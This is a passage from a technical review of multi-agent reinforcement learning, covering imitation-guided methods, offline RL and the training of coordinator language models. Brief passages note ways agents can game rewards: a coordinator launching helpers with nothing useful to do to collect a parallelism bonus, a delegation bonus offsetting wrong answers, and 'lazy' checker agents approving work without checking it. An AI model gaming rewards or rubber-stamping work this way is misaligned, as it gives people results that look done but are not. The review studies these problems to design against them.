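$Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the critics' estimate for the team, $\hat Q$ is its typical size, and $\alpha = 0.4$ is the weight of the penalty. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gate $g$ is 0.5 when the two policies score the same and falls to about 0.05 when the new policy is ahead by three times $\beta_g$, which nearly switches the penalty off.

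Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty never pulls an agent towards an action the critics would reject. Their formula doesn't quite guarantee this, because $g$ compares all the cloned actions with all the new ones and gives one number for the whole team. If two agents still need their cloned policies but the third has learned a better one, the gate can pull all three back towards the cloned policies.

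### IBMARL on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared IBMARL with three alternatives. MADDPG learned from reward alone, another method kept demonstrations in its stored experience, and the third added a cloning loss that shrank during training. There were four tasks. Three agents drove to separate goals, two steered a ball through a narrow corridor, three lifted a beam with a package on top, and three pushed a package to a goal. On the first two tasks, agents lose points for time spent away from the goal, so scores closer to zero are better. The beam score is the success rate, and the pushing score is how far the package moved towards the goal. All scores are averages over five training runs.

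| | Separate goals | Corridor | Beam | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 37% | 37.2 |
| Cloned policy | −48.7 | −137.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Reward only | −43.9 | −194.6 | 0.1% | −0.05 |
| Stored demonstrations | −19.6 | −85.9 | 0% | −0.06 |
| Fading cloning loss | −35.0 | −111.2 | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 42% | 21.3 |

The next table gives the median number of steps each method needed to overtake the cloned policy.

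| | Separate goals | Corridor | Beam | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 3 of 5 runs did | never | never | never |
| Stored demonstrations | 122,000 | 296,000 | never | never |
| Fading cloning loss | 198,000 | 296,000 | never | never |
| IBMARL | 47,000 | 104,000 | 2.33 million | 2.63 million |

Reward alone was enough only for the separate goals, where the goal regions were large enough to find by chance. The method with stored demonstrations also caught up there and finished slightly ahead of IBMARL.

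The beam task shows why acting on the cloned policy can matter more than storing its data. The stored demonstrations gave the critics examples of success, but the new policies couldn't reproduce the coordinated lift and dropped the package within a few steps. In IBMARL the team could use the cloned actions from the start, and these already succeeded 29% of the time, so the team kept collecting successes in situations it had reached itself.

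IBMARL's lead over the demonstrator on the beam is about 2.7 standard errors. In the corridor the lead is less than two standard errors, so IBMARL may only have matched the demonstrator there. In the pushing task it got only 57% of the way to the demonstrator's score, and that demonstrator delivered the package in only 28% of its episodes. The cloned policy was often wrong for some of the agents, so the critics had to learn which agents' cloned actions to use.

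These comparisons have few confounds, but IBMARL had three critics per agent and the other methods had one. Zhang and colleagues also tested IBMARL with parts removed, which better isolates the effects of those parts.

| | Separate goals | Corridor | Beam | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 42% | 21.3 |
| No cloning penalty | −19.4 | −111.6 | 33% | 17.3 |
| No cloning penalty, critics still choosing at run time | −19.8 | −81.6 | 35% | 19.2 |
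| All agents follow the same kind of policy | −21.5 | −71.2 | 42% | 15.3 |

In the corridor, the team without the penalty did well only while the critics could still choose the cloned action for it, because the new policies had not learned that action themselves. On the beam and in the pushing task, the penalty also improved the team that kept its critics.

Letting some agents take cloned actions while others took new ones helped only in the pushing task, where the team otherwise scored no better than the cloned policy. Lifting the beam needs all three agents at once, so the cloned policies tended to be right or wrong together, and choosing between all cloned and all new actions was enough.

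Zhang and colleagues repeated the corridor task with one researcher's 24 demonstrations, barely half of which had reached the goal. IBMARL overtook the cloned policy after 123,000 steps on average, while the alternatives needed more than 280,000. Its final score fell from −68.9 with scripted demonstrations to −87.7, so it no longer matched the scripted demonstrator. The method with stored demonstrations fell much further, from −85.9 to −132.9, probably because it kept training on inconsistent human play. The method with a fading cloning loss scored about the same with either demonstrator.

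The experiments all used simulations with two or three agents. The number of combinations doubles with each added agent, so ten agents would have 1,024 combinations and twenty agents would have over a million. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing for one agent at a time or scoring a random subset of combinations, but they have not tested either. IBMARL also needs a known reward, and its cloned policies can't improve after reinforcement learning begins.

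### When recorded rewards help

Sometimes a team can't practise and has only recordings to learn from. If the recordings include rewards, researchers can either ignore the rewards and clone the recorded behaviour, or use the rewards for offline reinforcement learning. Training both ways on the same recordings gives a fairly clean test of what the reward adds.

*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with expert recordings from StarCraft, simulated football and pathfinding. The offline method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions from recorded rewards and lowers the estimate for actions that rarely or never appear in the data. The table shows the results averaged over the tasks in each domain.

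| | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, six battles, win rate | 41% | 40% |
| Football, six tasks, win rate | 48% | 47% |
| Pathfinding, four map types, goals reached per step | 0.24 | 0.31 |

With the first two sets of recordings, the rewards made almost no difference on average, although CQL did better in a football drill on passing and shooting (60% against 44%). CQL led on every type of pathfinding map, but both methods performed very poorly there. On random maps both reached about 0.25 goals per step, while Nesterova and colleagues' own network, MARL-GPT, reached 1.16. MARL-GPT's input also marks which agent and which property each number describes, information the two simpler networks lacked.

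MARL-GPT trains on both labels and reward, but it mostly clones the recorded actions. Its policy loss gives each recorded action a weight of $1 + 0.1A$, where $A$ is the critic's estimate of how much better the action is than average. An action with $A = -2$ is still imitated, with a weight of 0.8. In pathfinding, even this modest use of reward seems to have hurt. Cloning alone reached more goals per step than the full method on random maps (1.46 against 1.16) and in the warehouse (1.47 against 1.02). The two were nearly equal on mazes and city maps.

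Nesterova and colleagues suggest that the reward terms made training less stable and that good rewards for pathfinding are hard to design. Their reward was 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 otherwise. A robot that steps aside to let another pass therefore gets 0 for that move, even though the move is useful in the planner's solutions that supplied the data.

Cloning recorded actions helped agents in a familiar StarCraft battle but hurt them in a larger one. When Nesterova and colleagues removed the cloning term, the win rate fell from 88% to 80% in the familiar battle of five against five, but rose from 0% to 47% in a battle of ten against ten, which was larger than any in the training data.

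*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares three losses for training one network design: cloning, CQL and Oryx, which estimates values using only actions that appear in the data. The training data were recordings from whole training runs, so they mixed clumsy early play with skilled later play. The networks were then tested on tasks outside the training data. A score of 1 means that a network performed as well as the system that produced the recordings.

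| | Warehouse | Foraging | Connecting paths | StarCraft-style battles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| CQL | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Rewards helped most in the warehouse, where the quality of the recordings varied most. Suppose robots in one spot turned left in most early recordings and right in most later, better ones. Cloning would learn a mix of the two, whereas the recorded rewards show that turning right worked better. The foraging data was mostly expert play, so rewards were of little use for telling good actions from bad, and cloning did as well as Oryx and far better than CQL. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simulated walking robots, where cloning did well on expert recordings but much worse on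 random and some mixed ones.

Hidaoui and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning generalises better than cloning when data quality is mixed. A method that uses rewards came first in every column, but not always the same one. CQL did slightly worse overall than cloning, and Oryx's overall lead was only a little more than one standard error. The agents in this benchmark chose their actions in sequence, so the results may not carry over to decentralised teams.

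### Losing the cloned skill

A team that starts from a good cloned policy can get worse when it begins to train on reward. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) identify one cause in single agents. Early in fine-tuning, an agent may visit only the opening part of a long game. The updates change the whole network, so the agent can lose its skill at later parts before it reaches them. With standard techniques for retaining knowledge, their agent for the dungeon game NetHack scored over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network.

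An unreliable critic is another cause. A critic trained mostly on successful recordings tends to undervalue unfamiliar situations and actions, so its first updates can make a good policy worse. Nesterova and colleagues therefore freeze the policy while the critic trains on new experience. In one StarCraft battle with an unfamiliar type of unit, the critic trained on 2 million samples first, and the win rate then rose from about 40% to 80%.

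The problem grows with the team, because several agents may explore at once and disturb what the others learned. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied StarCraft teams pretrained on recordings with CQL. When live training began, several methods' value estimates for the pretrained team's own games dropped rapidly. One of these methods was the single-agent forerunner of IBMARL, which also lets a frozen policy propose actions. Freezing a policy preserves its skill, but the critics' estimates can still fall so far that its actions are no longer chosen.

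Zhong and colleagues' remedy keeps a copy $Q_{\text{old}}$ of the pretrained estimates and trains the critic partly on the target

$$\max\left(Q_{\text{old}},\; r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(\mathbf{a}')\right)$$

so that a few bad early experiences can't quickly erase a high estimate. The weight on this target falls over time, in case the old estimate was too high. The method also divides the exploration rate by the number of agents. With five agents and a rate of 5%, the chance that at least one acts at random at a given step falls from 23% to about 5%.

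On the hardest battle, with recordings from a range of skill levels, their team won 71% of games, compared with 32% for a team that started from scratch. Their method led in five of the six settings for which they report final win rates.

Continuing to clone does not always protect the skill either. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies single agents that lose access to the original recordings once live training starts. A cloning loss can then only train the agent to copy its own recent behaviour, which quickly erases the pretrained behaviour and narrows the range of actions the agent tries. Freezing the pretrained model worked substantially better.

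In some cases the loss is temporary. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that one fine-tuned single agent got drastically worse at first, but after a million steps was better than when it started. With shorter training, the same method left most agents worse off. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) suggests that the initial drop may be unavoidable when the old data are gone. Real robots that can practise for only a few hours may do better with the cloned policy left unchanged.

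### Trusting a poor expert for too long

Protecting a team against forgetting can also stop it from improving. CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions makes sense while a team can't test them, but Zhong and colleagues found that keeping it on during live training did harm. In five of six settings, teams that kept the penalty finished below teams trained from scratch without recordings. In one battle, the team that kept it won 4% of games and the team trained from scratch won 53%. A team with the same pretraining that switched the penalty off when live training began won 75%.

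How long to rely on the recordings also depends on how well the team learned from them. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies cases by how the pretrained policy performs relative to the data it learned from. A policy that outperforms its data is itself worth preserving, while one that does worse may still improve with more training on the recordings.

Teams pretrained on poor data can still perform well after training on reward. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) pretrained teams on recordings of varying quality and then trained them on reward. Reward training improved the pretrained policy in all 51 configurations. Across 15 of these, each extra percentage point in data quality reduced the later gain by 0.93 points. At that rate, starting with data at 80% of the best score instead of 20% would give a team a 60-point head start but reduce its later gain by about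 56 points. On four tasks, teams pretrained on poor or random data finished within 10% of the best final score.

*MA-FPPO* (2026) also reports large improvements after pretraining on low-quality data, though its comparison doesn't account for collecting the data or pretraining on it. Such improvements depend on a reward that a weak team can earn. In StarCraft, a team gets points for each enemy it defeats, so even poor players receive some feedback. If the cloned policy had never succeeded on the beam-lifting task, IBMARL's critics would have had little to learn from.

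## Teams of language models

A language model working alone on a long task has to keep everything it has read in one limited input, so many systems divide the work among several models. In one common design, a coordinator splits the task, writes instructions for helper models and combines their results. In another, one model writes an answer, a second checks it and a third revises it.

Each model observes only the text in its input and acts by writing text. Unlike robots, the models can already read, reason and follow instructions, so training only has to teach them to divide work well. They also mostly take turns and read what came before, which avoids many of the clashes caused by acting at the same time. Credit assignment remains hard, because a long exchange among many models often ends in a single score.

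### Transcripts as labels

For these teams, a labelled solution is usually a transcript showing how a team divided a task and what each member wrote. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on such transcripts. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaManager, a coordinator that learned from transcripts of a larger model. The researchers had a 30-billion-parameter model coordinate helpers on mathematics problems, making eight attempts at each. They kept at most one attempt per problem, and only if its final answer was right. They preferred attempts that had recovered from a failed call to a helper or tool, and limited how often any one tool appeared. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the remaining 4,470 transcripts.

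The recoveries serve part of DAgger's purpose, because they show the learner what to do after something has gone wrong. The loss excludes everything the helpers returned, so the coordinator learns to write its own instructions but not the helpers' replies.

A label can be much shorter than a transcript. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), the coordinator chooses which of 21 agents to call next, and the label is that choice. It contains at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits and no information about the teacher's wording.

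Search can also produce labels, as in *MALT* (2024), an early method for training a writer, a checker and a reviser. With three samples per stage, the writer drafts three answers, the checker writes three critiques of each, and the reviser writes three revisions for each critique. That makes 27 final answers, which a program compares with the known solution. The method then passes these scores back to the critiques and drafts that led to them. If two of the three revisions after one critique are right and none of the three after another are, the first critique becomes the preferred example for training the checker. Each role gets its own labels this way, although the only outside information is whether the final answers were right.

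The team reward uses the same information directly. It is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known answer or the finished program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Designers often add terms for cost or correct formatting.

### One coordinator, with and without labels

Among experiments on language-model teams, the closest counterpart to the lever game comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*. Their coordinator, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads a question and writes a plan. The plan lists the agents to use, and gives each one a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and the earlier agents whose output it will read. Worker models then carry out the plan. Only the coordinator learns, in three stages:

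1. A 32-billion-parameter model writes plans for 500 training questions, and the coordinator trains on them for 32 steps.
2. The coordinator writes four plans for each new question, and the workers carry them out. A plan scores higher if the answer is right and the workers use few tokens, and lower if it has many agents, many links or a long chain. A plan that cannot run gets a negative score.
3. Reinforcement learning compares each plan with the other three for the same question. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The full system adds a separate signal for individual choices within a plan.

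The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA).

| Training of the coordinator | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 46.2 | 4.3 |
| Reward only | 48.5 | 75.8 | 65.0 |
| Labels only | 72.9 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Labels, then reward | 83.1 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| Labels, then reward with credit for single choices | 84.3 | 94.3 | 86.2 |

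The task, the coordinator's starting weights and the workers are the same in every row, so the differences do come from training. The amounts of training are far from equal, though. The labels took 32 steps, while the reward stage took 1,500 steps and about a day on four graphics processors. Labels alone still beat reward alone by 6 to 24 points. (The reward-only version probably had the credit for single choices too, since Chen and colleagues list it as the full system minus its labels.)

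Much of what the coordinator learned from the labels was probably the format. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%, but the untrained coordinator scored 4.3%. Most of its plans must have failed to run or to produce a usable answer.

This also helps to explain why reward worked so much better after labels. GRPO learns from differences within a group, and when all four plans give a wrong answer, their answers provide none. If each plan succeeds independently at the rates in the table, an untrained coordinator on AQuA would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers in only about 16% of groups, compared with 60% after training on labels. Yuan and colleagues applied the same principle when they chose problems for ParaManager's reward training, discarding any that a larger model had solved in all of eight attempts or in none.

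Training the same label-trained coordinator further on reward added between 6 and 12 points. This gain is a reasonably good measure of the reward's effect, but part of it may come from heavier use of the workers. On GSM8K, average token use per question rose from about 1,560 to 3,740, counting each of a large model's tokens as two of a medium one's. The reward already included a bonus for using few tokens, so the extra computation apparently gained more reward than it lost. Doubling that bonus led the full system to make plans that used fewer tokens, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 84% to 72%.

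### Dividing credit inside a plan

GRPO gives every token in a plan the same weight:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of plan $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If the four plans score 2.0, 2.0, 0.2 and 0.2, their weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A high-scoring plan might include a checker whose output no other agent needed, and training would still make the coordinator more likely to include one. *Maestro* (2025) notes that a global reward does not distinguish sound reasoning from a correct final decision, so a lucky correct answer gets the same reward as a well-reasoned one.

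Chen and colleagues therefore change one choice in a plan, run the changed plan and compare the scores. They delete one link between agents, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or assign a smaller model. Suppose the original plan scores 2.0. Without the link from the checker to the last agent, the answer is still right and the workers use fewer tokens, so the score rises to 2.1. Training then makes the coordinator slightly more likely to omit that link. The update grows stronger with the difference in scores, up to a difference of 0.5, so if removing a link made the answer wrong, the update towards keeping it would typically have the maximum strength.

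COMA's counterfactual baseline follows the same idea, but it uses a critic to estimate what would have happened. Running the alternative avoids the critic's errors, but the extra runs raised the number of tokens used in training by about 22%.

The main benefit was a 10% to 32% lower cost per question at run time. Accuracy rose by about one point on each test, which on AQuA is two questions out of 254. All three kinds of change make a plan simpler or cheaper, so they can show that an agent is unnecessary but never that one is missing. When the researchers doubled the weight of this signal, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

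Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, take credit from the helpers' own requests. In their system, PORCHESTRA, a helper that gets stuck can pause and ask the coordinator for a clearer goal, another tool or more steps. Each request may be evidence that an earlier instruction was poor. Their training method uses it as follows:

1. The model judges whether the coordinator's decision caused the problem. An ambiguous instruction counts against the coordinator, while a user who changes the request halfway through does not.
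2. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a short note on how to improve it.
3. The same model looks at the original decision again with the note added to its input, and so acts as a teacher.
4. The coordinator, which doesn't see the note, learns to match the teacher's choices. The final reward still counts through a separate loss.

Each criticised decision thus gets its own label without anyone writing a better transcript. The teacher knows how things turned out, which creates a risk of an imitation gap. For example, if a note says that a website was down, the coordinator can't learn to predict that from the original request. The judgement in step 1 should remove some of these cases.

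PORCHESTRA with this training improved the success of small coordinators by an average of 10.0% over existing training methods, on tasks in research, digital assistance and software engineering. PORCHESTRA also changes how helpers work at run time, so the gain may not come from the training alone.

Another approach removes part of the credit problem by training only one member of the team. Moonshot AI's technical report on its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a coordinator that creates helpers and gives them subtasks in parallel. The helpers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator treats their replies as part of its environment. This avoids having to decide whether the coordinator or a helper should change after a failure, and the coordinator does not have to adapt to helpers that are also learning. Moonshot AI used small helpers at first to save computation,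 then larger ones.

Helper models that stay fixed cannot learn to work better with the others. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several models together. The models answer separately and discuss their answers over several turns, and a verifier scores both the final answer and the discussion. In the paper's experiments, training the models individually did not produce effective collaboration, while training them together improved it.

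Few methods for training teams of language models assign credit to individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works up to May 2026. Of these, 23 attach a training signal to a whole agent and only two attach one to a message. One of those two estimates what would have happened without the message. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trained a coordinator to decide when to stop.

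### When the coordinator works alone

A coordinator trained on reward may stop delegating, which *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse. The cause may be the same as in the climbing game. Delegation increases the reward only when the instructions are clear, the helpers succeed and the coordinator combines their work correctly. Early in training one of these often fails, so working alone is safer even if good delegation would eventually score higher.

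Moonshot AI's reward for a response $y$ to task $x$ has two extra terms to counter this:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the result, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for creating helpers. A coordinator could exploit $r_{\text{parallel}}$ by launching dozens of helpers with nothing useful to do, which *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Trivial subtasks would still earn both bonuses, but training gradually reduces their weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, so that by the end the coordinator learns only from the result.

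The training tasks help too. Many require searching lots of sources at once and are hard for one agent to finish within the step limit. The limit counts only critical steps, which in each stage are the coordinator's steps plus those of the helper that takes the most, so it favours dividing the work evenly. Suppose a coordinator spends one step launching ten helpers, each helper takes 20 steps, and the coordinator writes the answer in one more step. The team takes 202 steps, but only $1 + 20 + 1 = 22$ are critical. If one helper took 110 steps and the other nine took 10 each, the team would still take 202 steps, but 112 would be critical.

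ParaManager's reward also includes a bonus for delegation. The reward is the sum of four parts, each worth at most 1: a correct answer, correct formatting, variety in the use of helpers, and efficiency. A coordinator that answers correctly and efficiently without any helpers can score about 3, because it loses only the variety part. One that delegates widely and efficiently but gets the answer wrong can also score 3. The bonus encourages delegation, but because the parts are added with fixed weights, it can also make up for a wrong answer.

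Training on labels first may be another defence, because a coordinator that has learned from transcripts of successful delegation is likely to delegate when reward training begins. Yuan and colleagues trained ParaManager in this order.

### Idle helpers and copied form

Agents can also keep delegating when it isn't useful. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem. Under a shared reward, a checker that approves the solver's work without checking it gets the same reward as the solver.

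Researchers look for such agents by measuring influence. They can replace a message with a fresh sample, or block the next model from attending to it, and see whether later decisions change. But an influential message is not necessarily useful, since a misleading one can change the answer too. Chen and colleagues test usefulness more directly by deleting links and comparing scores. Park and colleagues add incentives for discussion that corrects or persuades the other models, so a model that agrees with everything gets less reward.

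Supervised training can produce a different kind of empty teamwork, where the coordinator copies the form of a good transcript without the judgement behind it. The results of *COLLATOR* fit this description. After training on labels alone, the coordinator scored below the best single-model method on all three tests, by 1.6 points on MMLU, 11.6 on GSM8K and 3.2 on AQuA. The teacher's 500 plans had to be executable, but they may not have divided the work well. Training used few examples and only 32 steps, so more or better labels might have closed some of the gap.

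Yuan and colleagues check the result before using a transcript as a label, which removes plans that look professional but fail. The check cannot show which parts of a successful transcript mattered, so a transcript full of unnecessary helpers still passes if the stronger model would have solved the problem alone. Training on reward afterwards can remove some of this waste, especially if extra helpers lower the score.

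### Against a single model

Moonshot AI compared Kimi K2.5 working as a team with the same model working alone. The team scored 78.4 against 60.6 on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, and 79.0 against 72.7 on WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering. On an internal benchmark built to suit parallel work, it scored 58.3 against 41.6. Because both setups used the same model, these results don't show how much the labels or the reward contributed.

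The comparisons between teams and single agents also don't use equal amounts of computation. A team of helpers can read far more than one agent, and the critical-steps measure leaves out this extra work. On BrowseComp, much of the team's lead also came from a fixable weakness in the single agent. When the single agent was allowed to discard old material from its input, its score rose from 60.6 to 74.9, which reduced the team's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The time saving is clearer, since the team reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster.

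*COLLATOR* shows a similar pattern on shorter tasks. On GSM8K, the strongest single-model baseline, which samples several answers and takes the most common one, scored 93.3%. The fully trained team scored 94.3%, a difference of 14 questions out of 1,319. The team's lead was 3.5 points on AQuA and largest on MMLU, at almost 10. The single models were only prompted, while the coordinator had been through both stages of training, and the researchers did not give them equal computation.

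*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) does control for computation. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything an agent has read and $M$ is the message it writes for a teammate, then

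$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so each handover can lose something and never adds any.

This argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole input perfectly. The paper predicts that teams become competitive when an agent uses its input poorly or when the team spends more computation. Agents use their input poorly in long web searches, which fits the improvement in Kimi K2.5 after it could discard old material. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that when all members of a team run on the same model, one model playing every role in a single conversation matched or slightly exceeded the team at much lower cost. Neither result settles how teams compare after training, because a team that has learned to delegate might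 use the same tokens better.

Settling that would require training a single model and a team on the same tasks with the same signals, then comparing them with equal total computation at run time. Neither *COLLATOR* nor *Kimi K2.5* reports such a comparison.

Transcripts of teamwork can also train a model that works alone. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted runs of strong multi-agent systems into transcripts and trained a single model on them to switch among the roles. They then trained it with a reward on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting models set records at the time on web and programming benchmarks. All the roles share one input, so no agent has to summarise its findings for another, but that input can fill up on long tasks.
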